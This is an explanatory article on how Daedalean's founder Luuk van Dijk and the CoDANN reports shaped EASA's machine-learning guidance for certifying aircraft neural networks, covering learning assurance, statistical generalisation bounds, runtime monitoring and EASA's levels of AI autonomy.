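# Luuk van Dijk's influence on EASA's AI roadmap and aviation machine-learning standards

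## How aircraft software is approved, and how van Dijk came to work with EASA

Luuk van Dijk is a physicist and software engineer who founded Daedalean, a Zürich company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft. Between 2019 and 2021 Daedalean wrote two reports with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU. Both reports are titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN) and deal with how an authority could approve a neural network for use on board. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program gives good answers on example data. EASA later drew on the reports for its own guidance, while a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International began drafting a standard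 on the same problem. Van Dijk contributed to this work, as did his co-authors, his company and EASA's staff, and the public record does not always separate their contributions.

The problem that brought them together comes from the way authorities approve ordinary aircraft software.

### The approval of conventional avionics

Approval of avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, starts from the harm that a failure could do. Engineers list the ways in which each function can fail. A landing aid might go blank, for instance, or it might show a wrong glide path without any warning. They then class each failure by severity, and the class settles both how often the failure may occur and how strictly they must develop the software and electronics behind the function. For large aeroplanes the usual scale is this:

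| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a crew close to overload | 1 in 10 million flight hours | B |
| Major | Marked loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | C |
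| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | D |

Authorities accept higher frequencies for small private aircraft.

Software is given an assurance level because a failure rate makes little sense for it. Sensors wear out and chips break at random, and engineers can estimate how often. A software error is a design mistake that exists in every copy of the program and appears whenever the triggering conditions arise. The industry therefore relies on design assurance, a documented process of development and checking that gives confidence that engineers have found and removed a system's errors. A higher level requires more evidence.

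Two industry documents, ARP4754A for aircraft and their systems and DO-178C for software, set out what that evidence should be. Engineers draw the development cycle as a V, and *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes each level of it. Engineers work down the left arm, breaking the requirements for the whole aircraft into requirements for each system, then each item of equipment, then its software and hardware. They write the code at the bottom, then work up the right arm, testing the product at each level against the requirements for that level.

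Traceability links the two arms. The developer must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and must trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement may do something nobody intended, so the developer has to remove or justify it. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

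Both documents are means of compliance, which are methods that the authority accepts for showing that a product meets the law. The law itself is a general rule, such as EASA's requirement that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable. When a product has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, EASA can write a special condition, an additional requirement for that product or type of product. It did so for electric aircraft that take off vertically, as AVweb's *EASA, Airbus Partner On VTOL Platforms* mentions. For machine learning, EASA thought it could probably keep the main safety rule for large aeroplanes, but it lacked a means of compliance.

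### Why a neural network does not fit the V

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a landing aid, built by Daedalean, that has to recognise a runway in the picture from a forward-looking camera. A first network finds the runways in view. Once the system has locked on to one of them, a second network extracts the runway's geometry from a cropped image, and conventional software uses the result to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. At the upper levels of the V, the requirements look ordinary, and engineers can write them down and test them. The system must work in daylight and good visibility, on hard-surface runways, and must give the pilot the deviation from the glide path along with an estimate of its own uncertainty.

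The difficulty arises lower down, where requirements are turned into code. A programmer might hand-code "find the runway" as rules about converging edges, painted markings and the ratio of length to width, each with its own lines of code and its own test. People wrote image recognition software in roughly this way before deep learning, but Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it was far less accurate than the landing aid needs to be. A neural network usually has millions of weights in place of those lines of code. An optimisation procedure adjusts all the weights together in small steps to reduce the average error over a collection of labelled images. No written requirement determines whether a particular weight is 0.31 or 0.29, and an inspector would learn nothing about runways from reading the weights one at a time.

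Coverage testing is also much less useful for a neural network. A single image can make a simple network execute nearly all of its arithmetic, so a handful of test images could run every line of the program while leaving almost every real situation untested.

The training images are also part of the specification. Suppose engineers want the landing aid to work on any hard-surface runway but collect pictures only at airfields surrounded by grass. The network might learn to rely on the grass and miss a runway in a desert. A reviewer would find no error in the code and no requirement that mentioned grass, because the fault would be in the choice of photographs. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020), the agency's first plan for AI in aviation, cites a known case in which a network told wolves from dogs fairly accurately by using the snow in the background.

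EASA concluded in that plan that existing methods could not deal with the layers of a design that rely on learning. It expected written requirements to remain in use above those layers, where they describe the system's purpose, and below them, where they describe the hardware and basic software that run the network. The agency did not regard a trained network as random. A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same image, but it is hard to predict the output for an image that nobody has tried. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) still held that the behaviour of a model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

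### EASA's three levels of AI

EASA also classes AI applications by how the human and the machine share the work.

At Level 1, the software assists a human. One of EASA's examples is a program that sorts the safety notices a pilot has to read before a flight and picks out the most critical. EASA also put Daedalean's landing aid at this level in its first guidance on machine learning.

At Level 2, the human and the machine cooperate or collaborate. The machine automatically makes some decisions or takes some actions while the human oversees it. A virtual co-pilot that flies the aircraft while the human pilot monitors it would be Level 2.

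Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention in real time, as on an airliner with no pilot in control. The agency's current scheme also has a Level 0, for automated gathering and analysis of information that is not used to make decisions.

These levels are separate from the severity classes. A Level 1 landing aid only assists the pilot, but if it shows a convincing but wrong glide path, the pilot can still fly into the ground. Its software therefore needs an assurance level that matches the severity of that failure.

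### Van Dijk and Daedalean

Van Dijk holds a doctorate in physics. Before Daedalean he was a senior software engineer at Google in Zürich and at SpaceX, where he worked on infrastructure, flight software and machine learning, according to Revolution.Aero's short profile *Luuk van Dijk*. He founded Daedalean in 2016 with Anna Chernova, a mathematical biologist and licensed helicopter pilot.

According to *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot* (Head, 2019), the founders took the list of tasks that a candidate must perform to obtain a commercial helicopter licence and set out to build systems that would convincingly outperform a human at each one. By their count, 30 to 40 percent of the tasks involve the pilot's eyes. Existing rules are written for aircraft with someone on board who can see, and computers had only recently become any good at seeing. So Daedalean began with camera-based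 systems for spotting other aircraft, avoiding obstacles and finding a safe place to land.

The products were meant to help human pilots at first and eventually to fly without them. Van Dijk told Head that the business model of urban air taxis could not work for long if every aircraft needed a pilot. He also said that the economic promise of air taxis did not justify regulatory shortcuts, and that people whose lives depend on a system have a right to demand proof.

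By July 2019 Daedalean had tried its vision system on a Volocopter electric multicopter, without connecting it to the flight controls. Even a working system would be hard to certify, because no authority had an accepted way to judge the network at its centre. Van Dijk expected the existing processes to work almost unchanged, with a new means of compliance needed only for the design requirements of the subsystem that contains the network. The company went to EASA to examine that assumption.

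### The partnership contracts

The two sides worked under an EASA Innovation Partnership Contract. Under such a contract, the parties jointly study a new technology for which rules do not yet exist or are not yet mature, outside any certification process. EASA's *Innovation Services* lists the expected results: a judgement on whether the idea is feasible, agreed safety objectives where relevant, and first drafts of policies and guidelines, with a plan for changing the rules. EASA charges by the hour.

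The company does not buy an approval. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a reissue of the second joint report, opens with a disclaimer that nothing in it should create an expectation of future certification.

EASA had set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018, and in its 2020 plan it acknowledged that its staff did not develop AI themselves and risked falling behind the experts in industry. A partnership with a company let them study a technology early and look for gaps in the rules. In return, the company got EASA's technical advice and a grounding in aviation's safety culture, which EASA thought especially useful for newcomers. Daedalean was one of several companies with such contracts.

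The first contract with Daedalean ran from July 2019 to March 2020. It produced a 135-page report that used the landing aid as its worked example, and EASA published a 104-page extract. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used another Daedalean product, a camera system that detects other aircraft. This contract is dated 30 June 2020, though the trade magazine Vertical reported that it was signed on 1 July. Van Dijk said at the time that the partners would take "a concrete in-flight system through a certification trajectory" to find the open questions. They finished on 18 May 2021, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021).

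From September 2020 to September 2021, Daedalean also studied the landing aid with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US counterpart of EASA. One stated aim was to inform American certification policy.

### What Daedalean stood to gain

Daedalean wanted to sell equipment that the guidance would cover. The company could not certify its products for safety-critical use until an authority accepted a means of compliance, and until then aircraft makers had little reason to include them in their designs. Bas Gouverneur, who later ran Daedalean, said in an interview with Scerri (2025), *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company could start to engage more manufacturers once it had a certification.

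Because the partners worked out their ideas on Daedalean's own systems, its engineers also learned earlier than most competitors what evidence EASA was likely to want, and could organise their development around it. The company holds the copyright in the second report and used the collaboration in its marketing. On an undated web page, *Robust & Safe*, Daedalean states that the reports partly led to EASA's first guidance, and nearby gives a timetable for certifying products in 2023 and 2024.

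This interest is a reason to look closely at what the reports left out. Van Dijk told Head that it would not be feasible to certify a network that goes on learning in flight. Daedalean trained its networks on the ground and then froze them, so the restriction did not limit the company, though it might limit a rival. In its 2020 plan, EASA also called learning in operation incompatible with current certification processes. The agency published that plan while the first contract was still running, so its agreement is not fully independent evidence. There is still a sound technical reason for the restriction, since evidence about one set of weights may no longer hold once the weights change. EASA did not treat the first report as finished guidance. When it published the extract, it noted that the work rested on certain assumptions and a specific use case, and that its next step was to generalise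 and complement the result.

### Changes since 2024

Van Dijk no longer runs Daedalean. Gouverneur, previously chief technology officer of the Swiss aerospace company RUAG, replaced him as chief executive in September 2024, according to Scerri, although the company had planned the handover for October. eVTOL Insights' *Daedalean Announces Bas Gouverneur as New CEO* reported that van Dijk would stay on as executive chairman and head the company's relations with regulators, including EASA and the FAA. He said he would continue to lead the certification work.

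Destinus, a European defence manufacturer, announced its purchase of Daedalean in August 2025. It announced on 5 January 2026 that it had completed the deal, which it valued at 180 million Swiss francs (Destinus, 2026). Daedalean was to continue its civil work, but Destinus also wanted the technology for interceptors, cruise missiles and navigation without satellite signals. Gouverneur took a new post in charge of the group's military programmes.

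The announcement does not mention van Dijk. A leadership list that Daedalean published under Gouverneur also omits him, but it covers managers and advisers rather than the board, so he may still have been chairman at the time. His last documented position, from 2024, was executive chairman and head of regulatory relations. There is no public record of a role for him since the purchase.

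## Van Dijk's case for certifying neural networks and the method of the joint reports

Van Dijk made most of his public case in 2019 and 2020, while Daedalean was writing the first report with EASA and in the months after its publication. Many people in aviation believed that a neural network was a black box that no authority could ever approve. Aviation Today reported that he told an industry webinar in November 2020 that this belief had given Daedalean an opening to work out how the networks functioned and give regulators the tools and "the mode of thinking" to judge them.

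### A reproducible network and representative data

People often complained that AI is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input may give different outputs. Van Dijk told Head in July 2019 that this was a basic misconception. Training involves chance, but once the network is frozen, the same input always gives the same output. In 2020 he called the worry "a bit of a red herring", saying that the system is reproducible and that a developer has to show that the training and test data are representative enough of the randomness in the real world.

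This argument means that much of the proof must concern the data instead of the program. It also supports his refusal to allow learning in flight.

He was largely right about reproducibility, though the second joint report has two reservations. Processors that do many operations at once may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then changes the result slightly, so the flight computer's designers have to make sure it behaves reproducibly. A reproducible network can also be erratic, and Cima and colleagues mention errors so isolated that changing a single pixel might correct them.

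Van Dijk expected in 2019 that existing processes would need little change, but he didn't want regulators to be lenient. He said in 2020 that giving a non-deterministic system a pass would be a big mistake, because the first accident would have massive repercussions for the industry. He also rejected the attitude that "the old regulator should step aside". He thought machine learning could make flying safer, but said the public should not be satisfied until developers had proved it.

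His remarks about EASA were friendly. Vertical reported that when the second contract began in 2020, he praised the agency's "firm commitment to moving this topic forward" and the larger team of specialists it had assigned. The praise came from a Daedalean press release, so it is weak evidence of what he thought of EASA's rules. His known remarks on the agency concern the joint projects, not its second AI Roadmap of 2023 or its concept papers, which contain non-binding guidance for applicants. He also made no known comment on the FAA's AI roadmap or the EUROCAE and SAE committee, though he may have discussed them at meetings that left no easily found record.

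### The W-shaped process

In the first report, EASA and Daedalean turned the demand for representative data into a development cycle that provides learning assurance, the counterpart of design assurance for a component whose behaviour comes from data. The old V-shaped cycle becomes a W because engineers first train a model and check it on development computers, then convert it for the aircraft's computer and check it again.

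The cycle starts with ordinary system requirements, which engineers write under ARP4754A. For the runway-landing system, these would specify the kinds of runway, the light and weather conditions, and the distances and angles from which the camera may view the runway.

Data management comes next. Engineers collect images that match the requirements, annotators label the runway in each one, and the team divides the images into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate networks, and holds back the test set. Daedalean used both real and synthetic runway images. Trained annotators in Riga and Zürich labelled its traffic images. Van Dijk explained in TechRadar's *Daedalean* that the company had invested heavily in these teams because how they work with data is "also subject to certification requirements".

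Before training, the team decides which network designs to try, how to measure their errors and how to choose between them. For the landing system, one measure might be the distance in the image between the predicted and labelled runway edges. The team then trains the candidates, compares them on the validation set, adjusts them and repeats the process until it can choose the best network.

At the middle peak of the W, the team evaluates that one network on the test set. The result is reliable only if the test images played no part in choosing the network. A team that tried 50 networks on the test set and kept the one with the best score would be choosing partly by luck. Cima and colleagues call the first report's wording on this step "somewhat misleading" and clarify that the repeated rounds of training and validation belong to the previous step.

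Engineers also study the failures and pass them on to the safety assessment. For the landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues examined the worst results and blurred small squares of the runway image to measure how much each part affected the output.

In the second descent, engineers convert the model for the flight computer, then check its speed, memory use and accuracy there. Independent reviewers then check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements. A landing system trained only at grass airfields should fail this review if its requirements include desert runways. Finally, engineers test the assembled system against its requirements in the ordinary way.

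Van Dijk's 2019 forecast holds up well at the two ends of this cycle, where ARP4754A still applies. But the new means of compliance he expected for one subsystem has grown into seven steps covering the data, the training tools and the flight hardware as well as the network.

### From test scores to failure rates

Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on inputs that were not in its training data but come from the conditions in which it will be used. The joint reports rely on statistical bounds on the difference between a network's measured error and its true average error under those conditions.

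Some bounds depend on how flexible the model is. Statisticians measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, *d*. If a team has *n* training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the difference between the error on those examples and the true error is at most

√( (*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n* ).

For common network designs, *d* grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers. An object detector for a 12-megapixel camera can have around 100 million weights, so *d* would far exceed the number of images anyone could label, and the bound would be useless.

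Testing gives a better bound and requires no knowledge of the network's interior. Suppose engineers draw *n* test images independently from the conditions of use and score the error on each between 0 and 1. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the true average error lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) )

of the measured average, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100,000 images and δ set at one in a million, the margin is √(14.5 / 200,000), or about 0.0085. A network with a measured error of 1 percent would then have a true error of at most about 1.85 percent.

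That is a strong result for a test of this size, but aviation requires far lower failure rates. For large aeroplanes, a hazardous failure may occur no more than once in 10 million flight hours. To demonstrate this rate with 95 percent confidence by flying alone, a developer would need about 30 million hours without a failure (ln 20 divided by the target rate), or about 3,400 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

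The image test falls well short of this even in the best case. If the network made no mistakes on the 100,000 images, a sharper calculation with the same one-in-a-million risk of being wrong would still allow a true error rate as high as about 1 in 7,000. At six images a second, that would be about three errors per flight hour. The reports therefore treat the network as an imperfect sensor and rely on the rest of the system to stop its errors from becoming dangerous failures.

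### Moving the model to flight hardware

The second report deals mainly with this wider system and with what happens to a model after training. Its principal authors were Xavier Henriquel of EASA and Corentin Perret-Gentil of Daedalean, and van Dijk was one of the eleven other authors. Its example is a camera system for detecting other aircraft, including those that carry no equipment to report their position. Conventional software cuts each picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The network draws a box around any aircraft in a tile and gives each box a category and a confidence value. Conventional software then links the boxes from successive pictures into tracks.

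Developers usually train such networks on commercial graphics processors, whose makers keep many details secret. The training software is also very large; TensorFlow, a popular package, contained more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021. Cima and colleagues accept that qualifying these tools to aviation standards may be impossible.

The network also needs a flight computer that is fast enough and can be certified. The general-purpose processors that came with certification evidence were too slow for such a network, which can need about 10 trillion operations a second for one camera. Graphics processors are fast enough but hard to certify. An appendix on that problem stayed confidential until January 2024, when Cima and colleagues reissued the report. Programmable or custom-made chips give developers more control, but engineers may have to shrink the network to fit them. They can round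 each weight from a 32-bit number to an 8-bit one, which leaves only 256 possible values, or delete weights that contribute little. Either method changes the network, so the old test results may no longer apply.

Ideally, engineers would prove that the two networks give the same or nearly the same output for every possible input. Such a proof is often infeasible, so the report proposes relying on tests instead. A bound from testing depends on the data and the measured error, regardless of how the network was produced, so engineers can obtain a guarantee for the shrunken network by running the test images on the flight computer. They still compare it with the original as a check. The flight computer must carry out the network's calculations correctly, but ensuring this is a more familiar problem for hardware and software engineers.

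### What explanations can add

In 2019 van Dijk told Head that Daedalean had tools to look inside its networks and could make testable statements about how they would behave. The second report is more cautious. It says that nobody can make such a network transparent as a whole, and warns that explanation techniques may create false confidence if applied blindly. It describes two main uses for these techniques.

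The first is to find gaps in the data. During development, Daedalean's network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a part shaped rather like a cone. Engineers can discover such confusions by finding out which features of an image trigger a detection, and then correct the data.

The second use is to help the pilot, who can confirm a detection at a glance from a magnified picture of the aircraft. But missing an aircraft is usually the more dangerous error, and there is no comparable picture to prove that a piece of sky is empty.

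### Monitoring and tracking

All the guarantees assume that the images in flight come from the same range of conditions as the test images. In 2019 van Dijk said a developer must prove that a network shown an image completely unlike anything before will report that it doesn't know what it is seeing, "instead of randomly saying, 'There's a landing strip here.'" In the second report, this is the job of a monitor that looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the system was designed and tested for.

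Such a monitor is hard to build for images. A single colour tile consists of 786,432 numbers, and standard statistical tests work badly on so many at once. Engineers can instead check a few simpler quantities, such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast. If these fall outside the expected range, something is wrong, but an image can pass every check and still be strange in a way that nobody thought to measure. Engineers can also train a second network to compress and reconstruct familiar images, and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning, though the results are harder to interpret. No monitor catches everything, so Cima and colleagues ask developers to estimate how often unfamiliar images will go undetected.

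Tracking deals with errors in single pictures. A first detection creates a tentative track, which the system does not show to the pilot. Further detections confirm the track. If the network then misses the aircraft in one picture, the software can estimate its position from its earlier movement.

How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the network misses a nearby aircraft in 1 picture out of 100. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the aircraft in three given pictures in a row is about 1 in a million. But if the aircraft is dark and flying in front of a dark hillside, the second and third pictures will be about as difficult as the first, and the chance of three misses could stay close to 1 in 100.

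The report acknowledges this problem. It predicts runs of errors wherever the task is unusually hard or training images were scarce, and recommends measuring the error separately for different ranges of operating conditions, since a good overall average can hide poor performance in one of them. Balduzzi and colleagues later measured how long errors persisted in the landing system. The public report omits the traffic detector's detailed tracking analysis and its fault trees, which would show how failures of the parts combine. Daedalean withheld both as confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the complete system would meet its safety target.

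### Why a simple backup is not enough

Some engineers prefer to leave the network largely unproved and put a simple, trusted monitor beside it, which hands control to a simple backup if it detects danger. The standards body ASTM describes such an arrangement for drones, although EASA had not accepted it as a means of compliance. The arrangement can work for an aircraft taxiing along a centreline, because the backup can stop the aircraft.

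Cima and colleagues doubt that it would work for landing or for spotting traffic. A monitor that reliably detected every aircraft the network missed would itself have to be good at spotting aircraft, so its designers would face the original problem again. An aircraft in the air also can't just stop. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's failures and wouldn't make them less frequent.

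The report therefore assigns a high assurance level to the network, the tracking software and the out-of-distribution monitor together. It also limits the network to single pictures and leaves movement over time and, where needed, avoidance to conventional software. This agrees with van Dijk's advice in 2020 to take "well-defined subtasks of the art of flying" and build a system for each.

The consequences of failure explain the caution. If the detector fails without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course, the report classes the failure as hazardous when a pilot is on board to look out and catastrophic when the aircraft is fully autonomous.

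### Objections to the method

The most serious objection to Van Dijk's argument is that it requires representative data, and nobody can list everything that might matter in a photograph of the sky or a runway. The mathematics limits the average error with high probability, but only if the test images represent the conditions of use. Cima and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write at one point that correct data and learning assurance amount to a mathematical proof that the system is correct.

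It also assumes that the images are independent, and frames from the same flight usually aren't. If 100,000 images came from 1,000 approaches and the images within each approach were almost identical, they would be worth little more than 1,000 independent images. The margin in the earlier calculation would grow from 0.0085 to about 0.085.

Later work suggests that these problems remain open. In slides on a research project about approving machine learning, EASA observed that developers often don't address whether their data are complete and representative, and have few tools for checking. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, listed data-driven requirements, generalisation, uncertainty and the sufficiency of verification among the open research questions. They also tried EASA's process on a small system that recognises LEDs from their electrical properties. The system met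 key certification objectives, but a separate analysis found several reasons why its safety argument might fail, even though electrical measurements are far simpler than camera images.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes the conditions that a collision-avoidance system's data must represent in more detail than earlier attempts did. These systems work with quantities such as distance and direction, which engineers can list. The method may be harder to apply to cameras.

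Freezing the network also creates a problem, because its surroundings keep changing and developers will want to retrain it. The second report leaves the approval of retrained models for later work.

On failure rates, van Dijk replied that conventional software has the same weakness. In 2020, apparently referring to DO-178C, he said that nothing in the process guarantees that a system will fail no more than once in 10 million flight hours. That is true, and it is a fair answer to anyone who demands such a guarantee only from neural networks. But conventional code has the traceability that a network's weights lack. A neural network will also make some errors on ordinary images even when its developers have followed every step correctly. They have to estimate how often these errors occur and show that the rest of the system can tolerate them.

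## What EASA took from the joint reports and what it added

EASA had named learning assurance as a goal before the first joint report appeared in March 2020. Version 1.0 of the agency's AI Roadmap, published on 7 February that year, proposed four "building blocks" for trustworthy AI: an analysis of each application and its risks, learning assurance, explainability, and measures to limit any remaining risk. At that point learning assurance consisted of a short definition and a list of topics on which the agency still had to write guidance.

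EASA's list already included complete and correct data, independence between training and test data, and checks that a model keeps its properties on the flight computer, all of which the joint reports cover. But the agency had been working with Daedalean since July 2019, so the dates alone can't show whether EASA or Daedalean thought of an item first. The roadmap does not name Daedalean and mentions only partnership contracts with established companies and start-ups.

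When the report came out, EASA called it "a first major step" in defining learning assurance. The agency released draft guidance for Level 1 applications in April 2021, while the second contract was still running. AIN (2021) reported that the draft drew on findings from both joint studies, and Cima and colleagues also credit other industry partnerships and EASA's internal work. EASA published the final version, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, in December 2021 as Issue 01 of its concept paper. Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in March 2024.

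EASA gives Daedalean little more credit in its second roadmap than in its first. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) names the company once, in the list of references, as the author of the first joint report. EASA cites that report only for a definition of convolutional neural networks, a type of network suited to images, and refers readers to its own concept paper for the W-shaped process.

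### Borrowings in the guidance

The concept papers show the debt more clearly. The chapter on learning assurance in Issue 01 follows the W almost step by step:

| Step in the first joint report | Heading in Issue 01 |
|---|---|
| Requirements management | Requirements and architecture management |
| Data management | Data management |
| Learning process management | Learning process management |
| Model training | Training and learning process validation |
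| Learning process verification | Learning process verification |
| Model implementation | Trained model implementation |
| Inference model verification | Inference model verification |
| Data verification | Data and learning verification |
| Requirements verification | Verification of (sub)system requirements allocated to the AI/ML constituent |

EASA added sections on planning, quality assurance and configuration management (tracking which versions of the data, code and model belong together). These are standard in conventional software development.

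Daedalean took some of the wording from EASA. In its April 2021 draft, the agency renamed two steps of the W-shaped process. It changed "data verification" to "independent data and learning verification", which brought the training process into the final review. It also added "and integration" to the name of "inference model verification", the check of the converted model on the flight computer. Cima and colleagues adopted both names in the second report a month later and noted the change in footnotes.

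In its 2020 roadmap, EASA wrote that assurance should "intuitively" shift towards the correctness and completeness of the data, the removal of biases and the measurement of accuracy. The 2021 draft, which Aviation Today (2021) quoted, has a very similar sentence but adds that the data must be representative. EASA then identified the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on "sampled data sets can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

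Generalisation was the main mathematical subject of the first joint report, which EASA and Daedalean finished between those two texts. In slides about the report, EASA called a generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. The report probably influenced the new wording, although generalisation is a textbook idea and EASA could have found it elsewhere. In 2021, DEEL, a research project involving Airbus, Thales and other companies, published a white paper. Cima and colleagues describe its findings as compatible with their own.

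EASA's concept papers turn such ideas into numbered objectives that applicants must meet. Objectives DM-08 and LM-16, for example, concern the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model is supposed to work. Applicants must show that their data represent this domain and that their checks leave no dangerous gaps in it. The nearest passage in the second joint report describes the final review, which must ensure that the data "was correctly used throughout, and corresponds to the requirements". EASA's demand is similar but also covers the completeness of the testing. The agency's research slides list three more objectives, DA-03, DA-04 and DM-07, under complete and representative data.

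EASA seems to have raised the problem of moving models to flight hardware, and the joint project seems to have worked out an answer. The 2020 roadmap lists the "preservation of model properties" as a topic for guidance. The project then addressed the problem under the second contract, and Cima and colleagues made it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development computers to the aircraft.

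Of Daedalean's two products, only the landing system became a worked example in EASA's guidance. It takes up about seven pages of Issue 01 and about 14 of Issue 02, where the heading names Daedalean. Cima and colleagues expected EASA to add the traffic detector to its updated guidance, but neither issue lists it among the examples. EASA instead added an automatic taxiing system from a partnership with Boeing.

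The same people also worked on both sets of documents. Guillaume Soudain, who managed EASA's AI work, is the named author on both issues of the concept paper and one of six EASA authors on the second joint report. A passage found in both could as easily have come from him as from Daedalean.

### Ethics, security and the human role

Much of the rest of the guidance came from elsewhere. The ethics-based assessment is based on seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability, that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. EASA adapted the group's questionnaire to aviation, and the adapted version takes up more than 20 pages of Issue 02. EASA later surveyed people in the industry. According to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*, about two-thirds of respondents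 had reservations, and their concerns included data protection, liability and the limits of AI performance.

The statistics in the joint reports do not cover deliberate attacks, which fall under information security. In its 2020 roadmap, EASA gave the example of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. An attacker might also show a finished system an image designed to fool it. A bound on the average error is little help against such an image, because the attacker picks the worst input instead of drawing one at random.

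The human factors guidance grew most between Issue 01 and Issue 02. Because Level 2 systems make some decisions themselves, EASA concluded that it needed new design principles for how people and AI systems work together, which it calls human-AI teaming. Issue 02 has sections on how the two communicate, how they handle each other's errors and what happens when the system fails. The human factors chapter is about 35 pages long, nearly as long as the one on learning assurance.

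EASA also learned from other companies. It studied automatic taxiing with Boeing, whose engineers were due to present the work at an EASA (2025) research event in August 2025. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a partnership with Collins Aerospace to study formal methods, or mathematical proofs of how a program can behave. In 2020 the agency hoped that such proofs might make up for the lack of useful coverage testing, but by 2023 it was also warning that they are hard to scale up.

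The largest addition to the method came from a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). ActuIA reported that Airbus Protect led the project, with the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, on a budget of €1,475,400 from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. They began in May 2022 and spent two years studying whether data are complete and representative, whether a model generalises, and whether it stays reliable when its inputs change. EASA had adopted the W-shaped process before anyone had settled how to carry out its hardest steps, and it wanted concrete means of compliance for what it called the "challenging objectives".

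### Van Dijk's forecast against the full guidance

Van Dijk's 2019 forecast of a single new means of compliance therefore looks too narrow. In 2020 EASA partly agreed with him about the design rules for aircraft, but it already expected to adapt the rules on operations, maintenance and air traffic management to particular uses of AI.

By 2023 EASA was planning a new set of rules called Part-AI, with separate requirements for authorities, organisations and AI systems. It had also concluded that the work extends beyond the development cycle. Developers may need to control how they collect data before a project starts, and they have to keep monitoring a system's safety once it is in service. Pilots and engineers also need training to use and maintain the system.

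Van Dijk was talking about how to certify a product like Daedalean's, though, and some of EASA's additions concern Level 2 systems or follow from later EU policy. EASA also relaxes many objectives for less critical applications but does not waive the initial trustworthiness analysis, so even a Level 1 landing aid needs an ethics-based assessment. The means of compliance, the one thing he asked for, were still incomplete in March 2024. Issue 02 gives "anticipated" means of compliance only where practicable, and EASA planned to fill the gaps using MLEAP, certification projects and industry standards.

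### Assistance first, or autonomy

Van Dijk thought air taxis would eventually have to fly without a pilot to make money, whereas EASA's scheme starts with assistance and leaves pilotless flight until last.

The expected dates moved later between the two roadmaps. In 2020 EASA reported an industry forecast of autonomous commercial air transport by about 2035. In 2023 it moved single-pilot operation of large airliners from 2030 to about 2035, and put advanced automation between 2035 and 2050 and full autonomy after 2050. EASA describes the 2035 date as a prediction based on industry expectations, and it noticed that drone companies wanted to move faster.

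EASA chose the later dates mainly for technical reasons. It judged in 2023 that available systems could not adapt, reason or handle uncertainty as well as autonomous flight would require. It also doubted that machine learning alone would always give enough assurance for automatic decisions. The EU's planned AI law was another obstacle because it required human oversight, and EASA thought lawmakers might have to amend it before autonomous products could be allowed.

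The safety figures also support starting with assistance. Without a pilot, an unannounced failure of Daedalean's traffic detector is classed as catastrophic instead of hazardous, which makes the maximum allowed failure rate 100 times lower on the scale for large aeroplanes.

That argument depends on the pilot noticing what the machine misses. A pilot who has seen the detector work perfectly for 500 hours may stop looking out of the window, in which case the pilot adds much less safety than the calculation assumes. EASA acknowledged in September 2026 that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. This supports van Dijk's view that the machine must be good at the task on its own, though it doesn't show that the pilot can be removed.

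Part of the disagreement is about the word "autonomy", which EASA reserves for a system that can change its own goals or intended conditions of use without outside control. Van Dijk proposed frozen networks that each perform a well-defined task. An aircraft built from them could fly with nobody on board and still count as advanced automation, which EASA expected between 2035 and 2050. The rest of the disagreement is mostly about timing, and Daedalean's first products were Level 1 systems anyway.

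### Level 3 and other kinds of AI

EASA first offered guidance for Level 3 on 3 June 2026, in proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. The announcement (EASA, 2026) describes operations in which the human is at a remote location or absent. The roadmap had already divided Level 3 into systems whose decisions a human can override and those whose decisions nobody can, such as a drone that has lost its radio link and must land by itself. The proposal covers only systems built for particular tasks and excludes artificial general intelligence, which EASA considers impossible to certify at present.

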